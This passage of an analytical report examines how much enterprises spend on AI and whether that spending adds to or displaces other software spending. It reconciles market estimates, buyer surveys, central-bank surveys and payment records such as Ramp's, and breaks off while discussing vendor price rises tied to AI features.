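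IDC works from data on vendors' market shares and from surveys of the companies that resell their products. According to Dubach, it counts the full price a customer pays, including the reseller's margin and the labour of installing the system. Dubach estimates that consulting and deployment account for $60–80 billion of the $307 billion, and resellers' margins for another $40–60 billion. Software vendors' revenue doesn't include these amounts, although customers do pay them.

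Adding up vendors' revenue counts some spending more than once, because vendors sell to one another. In Dubach's count, makers of servers and storage, such as Dell and HPE, had about $73 billion of AI revenue. Only about $7.25 billion remained after he subtracted the chips, which he had already counted as revenue of Nvidia and its competitors. CoreWeave, which rents out AI servers, got 67% of its revenue from Microsoft, which resold the capacity to its own customers.

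Dubach's list of reasons is sound, but his amounts are rough. The deductions he lists to get from Gartner's estimate to IDC's add up to about $1.09 trillion, which leaves about $80 billion of the gap unexplained. His vendor figures run to May 2026, while Menlo's $37 billion is for 2025, and AI revenue grew a great deal in between.

Dubach's last step is the weakest. He counted only revenue that companies had reported in filings or that executives had stated in dollars, which came to $63 billion. He then subtracted $15–20 billion for sales outside the United States and $8–12 billion for older kinds of AI, which brought him close to Menlo's $37 billion. But Menlo's figure may cover more than the United States. Its survey respondents were American, yet Menlo compares the total with the global software market, and the 2026 figure is described as worldwide. If Menlo's figure is global, Dubach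 should not have subtracted foreign sales, and the close match is luck. He accepts that some of it is coincidence.

Estimates are much closer when they cover similar kinds of spending. For 2025, Menlo put spending on model APIs at $12.5 billion, and Gartner put spending on AI models at $15.5 billion.

In 2026 even these two figures diverged. In November Gartner forecast that spending on generative AI models would rise 82% to $51 billion in 2027, which implies about $28 billion for 2026. Menlo's run rate for everything except applications was about $99 billion in September, and most of that presumably went on models. Converting the run rate into a calendar-year total would explain only a little of the gap. Gartner may count much of the laboratories' revenue under other headings, such as AI software. Whatever the reason, its figure for models is now a poor guide to what firms pay the laboratories.

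### What the vendors disclose

Vendors' own figures don't have to be extrapolated from a survey, but few come from audited accounts. Only four of the 68 vendors in Dubach's count (CoreWeave and the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom) reported AI revenue in filings with the US securities regulator. US accounting rules do not require software companies to report AI as a separate segment, so their executives decide what counts as AI revenue and when to disclose it.

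Dubach collected these figures up to 17 May 2026:

| Company | AI revenue | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $37 billion | Yearly rate, stated by executives |
| OpenAI | $25 billion | Yearly rate, estimated by the research firm Sacra |
| Anthropic | $19 billion | Yearly rate, from its chief executive's remarks at a conference |
| Amazon Web Services | $15 billion | Yearly rate, stated by executives |
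| ServiceNow | $1.5 billion | Target for the yearly value of contracts in fiscal 2026 |
| Salesforce | $0.8 billion | Revenue from Agentforce, its AI agent product |

The laboratories' figures were soon out of date. Menlo estimated that by September enterprises were paying Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a combined $122.7 billion a year. The two sets of numbers also differ in scope, because OpenAI's $25 billion included consumer ChatGPT subscriptions, which are not enterprise spending.

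Adding up the table would count some revenue twice. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, so Dubach subtracts $11 billion from Microsoft's $37 billion for the overlap. He subtracts another $7 billion for Anthropic's sales through Amazon and Google, but that amount is his own assumption.

The size of the overlap depends on an accounting choice. Suppose a bank pays a cloud company $100 to use a laboratory's model, and the cloud company passes $80 on to the laboratory. If the cloud company records the sale as its own, it reports $100 of revenue, and the two companies together report $180 from a $100 purchase. If it records the sale as a go-between, it reports only the $20 it keeps, and the two companies together report $100. The private laboratories' public statements don't make clear how each treats such sales. Since OpenAI and Anthropic made up about 87% of the private vendors' AI revenue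 in Dubach's count, the treatment could change the total considerably.

ServiceNow's $1.5 billion is a goal for contracts, and a company recognises revenue from a contract only as it delivers the service. The figure is therefore not comparable with the others, so Dubach left it out of his totals.

Incumbent software vendors report little AI revenue relative to their total sales. Workday's AI products brought in $400 million and Adobe's Firefly $250 million. Dubach puts all disclosed revenue from AI applications at $21.2 billion, about 5% of a SaaS market he estimates at more than $400 billion. He suggests that either customers are adopting the products slowly or vendors are including AI in ordinary subscriptions without reporting it separately, but the disclosures cannot show which.

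Market estimates also can't show whether incumbents or start-ups are winning the market for AI applications. Dubach attributes $17.5 billion of the $21.2 billion to incumbents and $3.7 billion to private AI-native vendors, while Menlo's 2025 report gave start-ups 63% of the application market. Some of the difference comes from classification. For instance, Menlo counts ChatGPT Enterprise as an application and leaves out AI features in existing products, which are what many incumbents sell.

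### When an old licence becomes AI revenue

Suppose a vendor earns $1 billion a year from sales software. It adds an AI assistant to the product and "AI" to its name, then renews every contract at a 10% higher price. The vendor can now report $1.1 billion of AI revenue, although its customers are spending only $100 million more on software.

Bundling can also hide AI revenue. If the vendor includes the assistant at no extra charge and keeps the product's old name, it may report no AI revenue, even if many customers would have cancelled without the assistant. The $1 billion of sales that AI protected would then not appear as AI revenue in any disclosure or market estimate.

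According to SaaStr, Menlo's 2026 figures show that 13% of the additional AI spending went to incumbents that had converted their customers' existing seat licences into AI products. That comes to about $18 billion a year, much of which may be existing software spending renamed as AI spending.

The effect looks much larger in Gartner's figures. In May 2026 Gartner expected spending on AI software to rise by $170 billion in 2026, from $283 billion to $453 billion. Its October forecast was for all software spending to rise by about $193 billion. Together, these forecasts would mean that AI software accounted for 88% of the increase and that spending on all other software grew by only about 2%. The two forecasts date from different months, though, and some AI software may fall outside the software total. Ordinary products probably moved into the AI category when their vendors added AI features,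 since customers are unlikely to have nearly stopped increasing their spending on everything else.

Gartner also uses more than one definition of AI software. In November 2025 Gartner (2025) forecast that by 2026 the world would spend more on software with generative AI than on software without it. That implies spending of at least $732 billion on software with generative AI in 2026, yet Gartner's forecast for AI software is $453 billion. The larger figure presumably includes products in which AI is a minor feature.

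Menlo's narrower estimate is a better guide to how much AI could have added to software spending, because in 2025 it covered AI that firms bought as a distinct product. That spending rose by $24.5 billion in 2025, while Gartner's software total rose by about $155 billion. Even if the whole increase was new spending and Gartner counted it all as software, AI products contributed only 2.2 percentage points of the 13.9% growth. Price rises for AI features in older products would add to that.

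The possible contribution in 2026 is far larger. If spending followed the steady path from $33 billion to about $142 billion, it rose by $109 billion, more than half of the $193 billion increase that Gartner forecasts for all software. But any part of the $109 billion that came out of existing software budgets did not increase total software spending.

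## Surveys of technology buyers about their budgets

In Menlo's 2026 survey, technology executives attributed 55% of their added AI spending to net-new budget. In Battery Ventures' *State of enterprise tech spending* (2026), 78% of executives said they paid for AI at least partly by moving money out of existing budgets. Both results can be right, because Menlo's percentage is a share of dollars and Battery's is a share of firms. Neither figure shows what the firms would have spent on software without AI.

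### Menlo's split in dollars

According to SaaStr, Menlo asked respondents which budget their additional AI spending came from. Each budget's share therefore applies to the increase in spending, which was $143.8 billion at a yearly rate (from $33 billion to $176.8 billion).

| Where the added money came from | Share | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Net-new budget | 55% | $79 billion |
| Software budgets, kept by incumbent vendors | 13% | $18–19 billion |
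| Software budgets, moved to AI-native vendors | 9% | $12.6 billion |
| Labour and other budgets | about 23% | $33 billion |

The $12.6 billion is Menlo's own figure. The other amounts come from multiplying the shares by $143.8 billion, which assumes that about 400 American respondents pay for AI in the same way as every other buyer. Menlo applies the 55% to all "AI dollars" in one line of its summary, which would make $97 billion net-new, but applies the 55% to the increase in the body of its report.

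On these figures, 78% of the increase came from outside software budgets. If the same share holds for the estimated calendar-year rise of $109 billion in 2026, $85 billion of that rise will come from outside software budgets, equal to 44% of the growth Gartner forecasts for all software. This estimate is close to an upper limit, because it assumes that firms would have spent none of the $85 billion on other software.

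Menlo also seems to assume that little of the net-new money would otherwise have gone to SaaS. According to SaaStr, Menlo estimates that AI cut the growth of SaaS applications from about 13% to 11%, in a market of more than $600 billion. That is a loss of roughly $12 billion, nearly the same as the amount that moved from software budgets to AI-native vendors. If a tenth of the $79 billion in net-new money would otherwise have gone to SaaS, AI cut SaaS growth by another 1.3 percentage points.

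### Counting firms and counting dollars

Battery is a venture capital firm that invests in software companies. Early in 2026 it surveyed 100 senior technology leaders at companies with at least 1,000 employees. Of these leaders, 46% paid for AI with a mix of new and reallocated money, 21% used only new money, 20% took the money only from software budgets, 9% only from headcount and 3% only from infrastructure.

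To compare this with Menlo's result, suppose that every firm increased its AI spending by the same amount. If *m* is the part that the mixing firms took from new budget, then:

net-new share of dollars = (21 + 46 × *m*) / 99

The share of spending that came from new budget could be anywhere from 21%, if the firms that mixed new and existing budget used almost no new money, to 68%, if they used almost only new money. Battery's survey is therefore compatible with both Menlo's 55% and the 28% that Bajarin found in a panel of technology officers. The mixing firms would have to have taken 73% of their spending from new budget to match Menlo's figure, but only 15% to match Bajarin's.

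Menlo's 22% for software budgets is harder to reconcile with Battery's answers. If all the firms' increases were equal, those that drew only on software budgets would account for 20% of the dollars, and those that mixed sources could have taken only about 4% of their AI money from software. More likely, firms that paid for AI by cutting other software added less than firms with new money.

*Survey Says*, Battery's summary of the survey (Goering, Witte and Elsner, 2026), also overstates how many firms moved money from technology budgets. It describes the 78% as reallocating "existing tech budgets", but that total includes the 9% that drew only on headcount, so the share is at most 69%. It is lower if some of the mixing firms drew on headcount rather than technology.

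Madrona, another venture capital firm that backs AI companies, published a survey of 150 senior decision-makers in August 2026. Fu, McIlwain and Ramaswami (2026) report in *Harnessing Enterprise Value* that 45% of respondents had "a dedicated, net-new AI budget line", 23% had reallocated money from hiring or staffing, and 19% from existing software or subscriptions. These are shares of respondents, while Menlo's similar figures of 55%, 23% and 22% are shares of dollars, so the survey doesn't confirm Menlo's split.

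Madrona's three answers add up to 87%, which suggests that each respondent chose one. A firm with mixed funding would have had to pick the nearest answer, which may be why 45% chose net-new in Madrona's survey while only 21% of Battery's firms relied on new money alone. A new budget line also doesn't always contain new money, because a finance department can create a line called "AI" and fund it with savings from cancelled subscriptions.

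The same caution applies to money leaving legacy vendors. *Follow the Money* (2026), by Mayfield, also a venture investor, surveyed 266 executives from Mayfield's own network, and 56% said they were moving budget from legacy vendors to AI-native ones. In Menlo's figures, only 9% of the added dollars moved this way. Many firms may have moved small amounts, which would explain the difference.

### How heavy spenders raise the average

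The average enterprise in Menlo's survey spent about 2.5 times what it had planned on AI, while the median spent about 1.2 times. A few very large overruns can produce that gap. Suppose ten firms each plan to spend $1 million. Nine spend $1.2 million and the tenth spends $14.2 million. The median is 1.2 times the plan and the average is 2.5 times, but the tenth firm accounts for 57% of the spending and 88% of the overspending.

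SaaStr concludes that a small group of power users drives the totals. That follows only if the firms that spent more than they planned were also large spenders. If Menlo averaged the firms' ratios, a firm that planned $10,000 and spent $142,000 would raise the average as much as one that planned $10 million and spent $142 million.

Better evidence of concentration comes from the CFO Survey, run by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond, none of which sells AI. The Atlanta Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace* (2026) draws on 603 panel responses from November and December 2025, and on 145 from other financial executives by mid-January. It reports that 80% of firms would invest in AI during 2026. According to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*, the median firm expected to invest $35,000, while the mean was $8.3 million, 237 times as much.

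The median firm in that sample had 118 employees, so $35,000 is roughly $300 per employee. In an earlier release from the same survey, the Richmond Fed (2025) reported that increases in AI-related spending would be widespread, "particularly among small firms". Most of these increases can be small, with a few large companies accounting for most of the total.

Investors usually survey large companies. *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, from the venture capital firm a16z, surveyed 100 executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million. More than half of the companies had over 10,000 employees. a16z said it focused on large enterprises because they hold most IT budget dollars. That makes sense for estimating a market, but the results are a poor benchmark for the budget of a firm with 118 employees.

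### Plans for total technology budgets

Battery also asks executives how they expect their whole technology budget to change. The share planning an increase rose from 46% in early 2023 to 81% in early 2026, though not steadily.

| Survey | Increase of any size | Increase above 10% | No change | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 46% | 6% | 27% | 27% |
| Q3 2023 | 53% | 4% | 18% | 29% |
| Q1 2024 | 55% | 8% | 23% | 22% |
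| Q3 2024 | 74% | 19% | 11% | 15% |
| Q1 2025 | 70% | 15% | 13% | 17% |
| Q3 2025 | 65% | 15% | 18% | 17% |
| Q1 2026 | 81% | 22% | 8% | 11% |

These figures start after ChatGPT's release, so they can't show whether plans changed because of it. They cover hardware and services as well as software. Most of the planned increases were 10% or less, which higher prices could use up.

Some of the latest rise may come from a change in who answered. The executives in Battery Ventures' *State of Enterprise Tech Spending* (2025) controlled $44 billion of annual technology spending. Six months later, the same number of respondents controlled $66 billion in the next survey. (Battery estimates the later total from the midpoints of budget ranges, and the top range, above $1 billion, has no midpoint.) Even with two random samples of 100, the 16-percentage-point rise, from 65% to 81%, would have a margin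 of error of about 12 points.

In the latest survey, 98% of respondents were increasing their AI spending, but only 81% expected their total technology budget to grow. At least 17% were therefore increasing AI spending without expecting their total budget to grow. If the AI spending comes out of the technology budget, those firms have to spend less on other technology.

Buyers' plans can also turn out wrong in either direction. Menlo's respondents spent more on AI than they had planned, while Battery's deployed it more slowly than planned. At one point, the share of Battery's respondents with generative AI in production was 42 percentage points below the forecast from an earlier survey. Battery nevertheless describes enterprises as beating their timelines.

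### What executives see, and what they call new

A chief information officer may not know how other departments paid for their AI. Madrona's respondents said central IT owned the AI budget at 58% of their organisations, and heads of business functions did at 38%. If a marketing department cancels two subscriptions to pay for an AI tool, the chief information officer may see only the new tool and report it as additional spending. All of Battery's respondents were technology leaders, so this problem could affect its results more than Madrona's.

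Even an executive who sees every purchase has to decide what "net-new" means. Suppose a company's software budget would grow from $100 million to $108 million with or without AI, and the company spends the whole $8 million increase on AI. The executive can honestly call that money net-new, because the company cut no other budget to find it. But the company would otherwise have spent the $8 million on other software, so AI hasn't increased its total software spending.

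The net-new share can understate the effect of AI on software spending as well as overstate it. When a company pays for AI out of its hiring budget, its software spending rises, but the survey counts the money as reallocated. A better survey would ask each firm how much it had budgeted for all software before it decided to buy AI, and how much it ended up spending.

### What central banks have asked

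For *Technology Investment and AI* (2025), Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) staff held guided interviews with firms about technology investment as a whole. They received 105 responses between June and August 2025, mostly from medium-sized and large firms. They asked how significant each type of technology had been as a share of the firm's total investment over the past five years, and what the firm expected over the next three.

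Cybersecurity and upgrades to internal software had been the largest items in the surveyed firms' recent technology spending. Many firms had replaced customer databases and planning systems that were nearing the end of their lives. Just over 20% had invested in AI and machine learning, but 80% expected to do so within three years, according to HCAMag's *RBA closely monitoring AI's impact on economy*. Much of the recent spending therefore had causes other than generative AI. The firms expected technology to take a larger share of their investment, but the survey did not quantify the increase.

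The Bank of Canada came closer to asking about the effect of AI itself. *Survey Evidence on Firm AI Adoption and its Implications* (Chawla and Arnburg, 2026) analyses 314 responses from December 2025. After asking firms which AI technologies they used or expected to use, the Bank asked: "How do you expect this to affect the capital expenditure of your firm?" The possible answers were an increase or decrease of 10% or more, an increase or decrease of less than 10%, and no material impact.

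Over the following three years, about 20% of firms expected AI to add less than 10% to their capital spending, 10% expected it to add more, and 4% expected it to reduce their spending. The Bank did not ask firms that had no plans to use AI, and the published shares for the three-year period add up to about half of the sample.

This wording avoids the problem of deciding which money is net-new, because the question is about the difference AI makes to capital spending. But capital spending leaves out most subscriptions and tokens, so a Canadian firm could double its payments for AI models and truthfully answer that AI had no material impact. The Richmond Fed's *Capital and AI Investment in the Fifth District* (Ngo and Waddell, 2026) notes that many firms have been spending on subscriptions and training as they work out how to use AI.

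In a European Central Bank survey from the last quarter of 2025, European firms expected to put an average of 9% of their total investment over the next 12 months into AI (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, 2026, *Adopting and investing in AI*). The average was 4% among firms that did not yet use AI and 20% among those making significant use of it. A higher share does not necessarily mean more spending on AI, because a firm can also raise the share by cutting back on machinery and other software.

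## Payment and procurement records

Companies that process other firms' payments have records of what those firms actually spent. The best-known figures come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill-payment software and sells tools for controlling AI costs. In early 2024, its customers' AI spending was up 293% on a year earlier, while their total software spending was up 6%, according to Ramp's *The latest trends in AI spending*. By September 2026, AI made up 5.77% of their non-payroll spending, according to Ramp's AI index. That may be enough for AI to visibly affect total software spending, although a small group of heavy spenders accounts for most of the AI spending.

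### From payments to statistics

A card record may show only a merchant's name and an amount. To find AI purchases, Ramp matches merchant names to AI vendors and also reads the items on the receipts and bills that customers upload. The items matter when one vendor sells many things, as Google and Amazon do. *The AI Application Spending Report* (2025), by Moore, Andrusko and Amble of a16z, uses payments by more than 200,000 customers of Mercury, a financial technology company popular with start-ups. It could not separate spending on Google's Gemini models from spending on Google Cloud.

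The analyst must next choose which customers to include. Ramp drew on about 30,000 firms for its *Business Spending Report Spring 2025* (2025) and on more than 85,000 by autumn 2026. If 100 customers each spend $10,000 a month on software and 20 firms with the same spending join them, the total rises by 20% even though no firm has spent more.

Comparing the same firms in both months removes that error. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, describes in *Ramp Spend Share Index* how the company does this for its general index of business spending, which compares only firms that were active in two consecutive months. But a new customer might put its travel on Ramp's cards in January and move its software bills to Ramp in March. Because the firm was active throughout, it would stay in the comparison, and its software spending would appear to jump even though only its payment method had changed.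 Ramp uses machine-learning models to estimate and remove these early increases, as well as the declines that occur when a customer is leaving.

Ramp then combines the changes using a Törnqvist formula, which weights each part's growth by its average share of spending in the two months. Ramp also caps the influence of each size group, which keeps the largest firms from dominating the index. The caps could make the index understate growth in total dollars if those firms are raising their spending fastest.

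An analyst could instead follow the same firms for several years, but this would leave out firms that closed and stopped buying, and firms founded after the start, which may buy more AI.

Spending categories can also change the result. Ramp's general index has separate categories for AI, for software and IT, and for cloud computing, so a firm that replaces a software subscription with AI tokens appears to spend less on software.

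Figures for the same month can also differ between reports. According to Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026), 16.7% of firms paid Anthropic in January 2026. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Summer 2026* (2026) gives 43.5% for July and a rise of 21.8 percentage points since January, which implies a January figure of 21.7%. New Ramp customers or better matching of vendors could explain the five-point difference. Building a trend from figures in different reports is therefore risky.

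### Ramp's figures from 2024 to 2026

| Date | AI | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Spending up 293% in a year | Total up 6% in a year |
| Early 2025 | Monthly spending in New York up 527% in a year, to $2 million | Share of card spending stable at small and medium-sized firms |
| Spring 2026 | Average monthly spending on tokens 13 times that of January 2025 | Incumbents keep more than 70% of spending on sales and product-analytics tools |
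| July 2026 | Median paying firm spends $11.95 per employee per month | Spending on specialised and seat-based products rising |
| September 2026 | 5.77% of spending apart from payroll | No new figure |

These figures come from different samples and measure different things, so they do not form a single series. New York's growth, for example, comes from a list of the fastest-growing cities. But in each period AI spending grew quickly, and spending on other software showed no sign of collapsing. Ramp's 2025 and 2026 reports do not give total software spending per firm in dollars, so they can't show how much the total grew.

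Growth in AI spending has since slowed sharply. A 13-fold rise between January 2025 and March 2026 is an average of about 20% a month. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that Ramp customers' AI spending rose only 1.65% in October 2026. If that pace is typical of the wider market and lasts through December, the earlier estimate of $142 billion for enterprise AI spending in 2026, based on Menlo's figures, is about $10 billion too high.

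Falling prices are a large part of the slowdown. Ramp also tracks tokens directly for customers that link their AI provider accounts to its software. Between the weeks ending 25 September and 23 October, these firms' token use rose 37.1% and their spending on tokens rose 8.9%. The average price per token therefore fell by about 21% (1.089 ÷ 1.371 = 0.794). *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026), also citing Ramp's data, reported an earlier fall of 41% between March and September. Some of these declines may reflect firms moving to cheaper models rather than price cuts on the same model.

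AI spending is very uneven, as it is in the surveys of buyers. In September the median firm that paid for AI spent $15.70 per employee per month, while the median firm in the top 1% spent $9,568. Kharazian calculates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue, and that most of these businesses are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services.

### The arithmetic of a small share

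The effect of AI on total software spending depends on how large AI was at the start as well as on how fast it grew:

points added to total growth = AI's starting share of the software bill × growth in AI spending

A hypothetical firm spends $1 million a year on software, including $20,000 on AI. If its AI spending rises by 293%, to $78,600, the extra $58,600 adds 5.9 percentage points to the growth of its total software spending.

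That is almost exactly the 6% total growth in Ramp's early figures. If those figures count AI as software, AI's starting share cannot have been much above 2% unless spending on other software fell. It could have been much lower. At 0.5%, AI would have added only 1.5 points and other software the rest. So the two growth rates alone cannot show whether AI caused nearly all of the increase or only a quarter of it.

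Spending on a single vendor can grow even faster while adding less to total software spending. Fortune (2025) reported that customers of Brex, another corporate-card company, increased their spending on the AI coding tool Cursor by 1,000% in 2025. If Cursor had started at 0.1% of their software bill, that increase would have added 1% to the bill. The 1,000% figure comes from a ranking that Brex designed to find private companies likely to keep growing, so it does not represent AI vendors in general.

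Annual growth in US software investment ranged from 7.3% to 12.7% between 2021 and 2025, so if AI added less than about 5 percentage points to growth, the effect could look like ordinary variation. The faster AI spending grows, the smaller its share of software investment needs to be to add 5 points.

| Growth in AI spending over a year | Starting share needed to add 5 points |
|---|---|
| 293% (Ramp, early 2024) | 1.7% |
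| 120% (median firm in Menlo's 2026 survey) | 4.2% |
| 22% (Ramp's October 2026 pace, continued for a year) | 23% |

Ramp's 5.77% is AI's share of all non-payroll spending, including rent, travel and advertising. AI's share of the software bill must be higher. If software and AI together made up 20% of non-payroll spending, AI would be 29% of the software bill, and 22% growth in AI spending would raise the whole bill by about 6%. The 20% is an assumption, and some of what Ramp counts as AI spending may be rented computing power rather than software.

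### Tropic and Zip

Tropic and Zip sell software that firms use to manage their purchasing. Their records can include requests, contracts and renewals as well as payments.

*Software Spending Is Up, Prices Are Rising* (Georgia CEO, 2025) reports that software spending rose 10% in 2024, based on Tropic's analysis of $11 billion of corporate technology spending. US software investment rose 7.5% that year, according to the BEA. OpenAI grew fastest among Tropic's vendors, at 146%, but it could account for the whole 10% rise only if it had made up 6.8% of software spending the year before. That is unlikely, given how small AI's share was among Ramp's customers in early 2024.

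Tropic attributes part of the increase to vendors that added AI features and raised their prices. It does not separate that part from other price rises or from extra purchases. Tropic has an interest in drawing attention to price rises, because it sells help with negotiating contracts.

Tropic, unlike Ramp, gives software spending per firm. Companies with 1,000 to 10,000 employees spent an average of $21 million a year, and small businesses spent $1.9 million. For the larger group, that is between $2,100 and $21,000 per employee. In July 2026 the median large firm on Ramp spent $3.39 per employee per month on AI. That is about $41 a year, or between 0.2% and 2% of Tropic's per-employee figure. The comparison is rough because it sets a 2026 median against a 2024 average, and Ramp counts any firm with 100 employees as large. Still, it suggests that a typical large firm could double its direct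 spending on AI and add no more than 2% to its software bill.

Zip's figure is higher. In 2026, 8% of what Zip's customers spent went to AI providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Sierra and Cursor, according to The Information's *New Data Show Anthropic, OpenAI and Other Upstarts Are Eating into Software Budgets*. The customers that Zip names are mostly large enterprises, including the insurer Prudential and the chip maker AMD. Two of the AI providers are also Zip customers, Anthropic according to Zip and OpenAI according to Digital Commerce 360.

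AI providers' share of a firm's spending can rise while its spending on other vendors also grows. Suppose a firm's total spending grows from $100 million to $110 million, and AI's share grows from 3% to 8%. Spending on everything else falls from 97% to 92% of the total but rises from $97 million to about $101 million. To show that AI is reducing spending on other software, Zip would need to report that spending in dollars for the same customers over time.

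### Who and what the records leave out

Payment companies' customers are not a random sample of businesses. Less than 10% of Ramp's active customers are software start-ups, but its typical customer is larger than most US firms. Ramp also acknowledges that its customers grow faster and adopt technology more readily than the average business. This probably helps explain why the share of firms that pay for AI in Ramp's data is much higher than the share that report using AI to the Census Bureau. Other panels are narrower. Cledara's *The 2025 Software Spend Report* (2024), for instance, covers about 600 businesses and focuses on technology companies.

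Kharazian argues that Ramp's customers show where other businesses are heading. That is plausible for whether they will buy AI, but less so for how much they will spend. The median venture-backed firm on Ramp spent $76.29 per employee per month in July 2026, compared with $7.38 at firms owned by private equity. A construction company may never need as many tokens per employee as a software start-up.

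Some AI use never appears in payment records as an AI purchase. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) cautions that Ramp's adoption figures leave out free tools and AI features inside other software. In March 2025, only 0.1% of firms in Ramp's data paid Google for AI. Ramp's *Business spend signals* notes that Google bundles Gemini into its Workspace office software, so many more firms could have been using it. If a firm buys Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud, its records may likewise show only a larger cloud bill, unless the invoice lists the models separately.

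AI features are becoming easier to see in payment records as vendors start to charge for them. In the year to July 2026, 14% of traditional SaaS vendors billed Ramp customers for an AI feature, up from 8% a year earlier. Usage-based pricing accounted for 36% of spending on these features. Kharazian's *The death of SaaS has been greatly exaggerated* reports that usage-based pricing made up 4–6% of all spending with more than 200 traditional vendors. If the two groups of vendors are similar, separately billed AI features make up at most about a sixth of what customers pay them (6% ÷ 36%).

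The spending that payment records capture also depends on how a firm pays. An employee might put a $20 subscription on a card, while the finance department pays a $500,000 contract by invoice. Most of Ramp's payment volume comes from invoices, but its early 2025 charts of spending by category cover only cards, so they could miss a large change in software contracts. Mercury's data also leave out anything its customers buy with another company's card.

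Invoices can also misrepresent when a firm uses software. If a firm pays $120,000 in January for a year of software, the payment appears in only one month, though the firm uses the software for twelve. Ramp counts a firm as an AI adopter in any month with an AI payment. Unless Ramp uses the contract to fill in the other months, a firm that pays each January would seem to stop using AI in February.

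### Cancellations, timing and shifts between budgets

Despite these gaps, payment records can show a change in behaviour within weeks, even one that executives might not mention in a survey. Holmes reported in *Why Some Companies Are Canceling ChatGPT Subscriptions* that the share of Ramp customers paying for AI fell from 42.5% in May 2025 to 42% in June. Most surveys that year still asked firms about plans to expand.

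Monthly records also help to show whether firms are switching AI vendors or adding new ones. Between January and July 2026, the share of firms paying Anthropic rose by 21.8 percentage points, while the share paying OpenAI fell by only 1.4 points. Of the firms that paid either company, 52% paid both. Most of Anthropic's gain therefore can't have reduced OpenAI's customer numbers, although some firms may have kept both accounts and moved most of their spending to Anthropic.

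Procurement records also include contract length. Tropic found that the average contract had lengthened by 6% to 14.2 months. A firm with a contract of that length may keep paying for a product for a year or more after deciding to replace it, so spending can respond to AI with a long delay.

Usage data from connected accounts can be even more detailed. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, examined which days businesses used tokens. If use were spread evenly through the week, each day would account for 14.3%. Sunday's share was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5% share of card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI work. The pattern is good evidence against agents running around the clock, but it can't show how closely people supervise agents on weekdays.

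Payments also show which departments use AI. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026. Customer support accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. Since a few firms dominate AI spending, a handful of large customer-service projects could have caused much of that jump.

Because the same records cover many kinds of purchase, researchers can use them to test whether AI money came from outside the software budget. Ramp found that freelance marketplaces' share of its customers' spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, which it attributes to firms replacing freelancers with AI. The period begins a year before ChatGPT's release, so AI may not explain the whole decline. Even if all of that money had gone to AI, the drop of 0.52 percentage points would account for only about a tenth of AI's 5.77%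 share of spending in September 2026.

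## Whether generative AI caused the change in spending

Generative AI probably caused part of the recent growth in software spending, but there is no good estimate of how much. Between 2022 and 2025 firms came out of a pandemic, faced a steep rise and then a fall in interest rates, and had to adapt to two changes in tax law. Any of these could also have changed what they spent on software.

### Other possible causes

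During the pandemic, firms bought software for remote work and online sales sooner than they otherwise would have. Spending did not later fall back towards its old trend, as it would have if firms had only brought purchases forward. In each year from 2022 to 2024, US software investment was about 8.5% above where it would have been if it had kept growing at its 2012–2019 rate after 2019, and in 2025 it was 10% above. The pandemic seems to have raised software spending permanently, and something else added a little more in 2025.

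Interest rates are harder to rule out. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% in 2023, then began cutting it in September 2024. Growth in software investment slowed and recovered at roughly the same times. High rates make it expensive to borrow for a large project and reduce the money investors put into start-ups, which buy a lot of software. AI spending rose sharply just as rates came down, so national totals don't show how much each contributed. But rates in 2025 were still well above those of most of the 2010s, when software investment grew more slowly, so cheaper borrowing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

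General inflation accounts for much of the growth in 2022 but not for the pickup in 2025. The last column below adjusts growth for consumer price inflation, which is steadier than the official software price index.

| Period | Software investment | Consumer prices | Growth beyond inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2019, yearly average | 7.4% | 1.6% | 5.7% |
| 2021 | 11.5% | 4.7% | 6.5% |
| 2022 | 12.7% | 8.0% | 4.4% |
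| 2023 | 7.3% | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 2024 | 7.5% | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| 2025 | 8.9% | about 2.7% | 6.0% |

Inflation-adjusted growth in spending nearly doubled between 2023 and 2025, but only to about its average before the pandemic. This makes it hard to distinguish a modest boost from AI from a return to normal.

The tax changes apply mainly to software that firms develop. From 2022, US firms had to deduct the cost of domestic software development over five years instead of all at once. A firm that spent $1 million could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, which at the 21% corporate rate added $189,000 to that year's tax bill. The firm got the money back through deductions in later years. In July 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction.

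The timing of software investment is a poor fit for a large effect from these rules, although some firms may have expected the change and acted early. With a large effect, in-house investment should have slowed in 2022, but it grew by about 10% in both 2022 and 2023. Growth in total software investment should have sped up after the new law in July 2025, but it slowed from an annual rate of 11.4% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 7.6% by the first quarter of 2026.

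The cloud companies' own purchases explain much of the boom in technology spending but little of the growth in software spending. In October 2025, Gartner estimated that spending on data centre systems, which it counts separately from software, would rise 46.8% that year. Excluding those systems lowers the growth of total IT spending from 10% to about 7.4% but doesn't change the software figure. The BEA does count software that cloud companies write for themselves, but all in-house software was only 14% of US software investment in 2024, and its growth slowed that year.

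That leaves interest rates as the most plausible alternative to AI as an explanation for the change in spending in 2025. AI spending was at least large enough by then to have contributed, since worldwide spending on AI products rose by $24.5 billion that year, according to Menlo's figures.

### Price rises and bundled AI

AI can raise a firm's software bill even if the firm never chooses to buy AI. Lovelock, the Gartner analyst, said in October 2025 that generative AI features had spread through the software that enterprises already owned and that "these features cost more money".

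Several large vendors have raised list prices while adding AI. The prices below are from 9to5Google for Google, CIO Dive for Salesforce and its messaging product Slack, and Foley (2025), *Microsoft to increase Office suite prices across the board starting July 2026*, for Microsoft.

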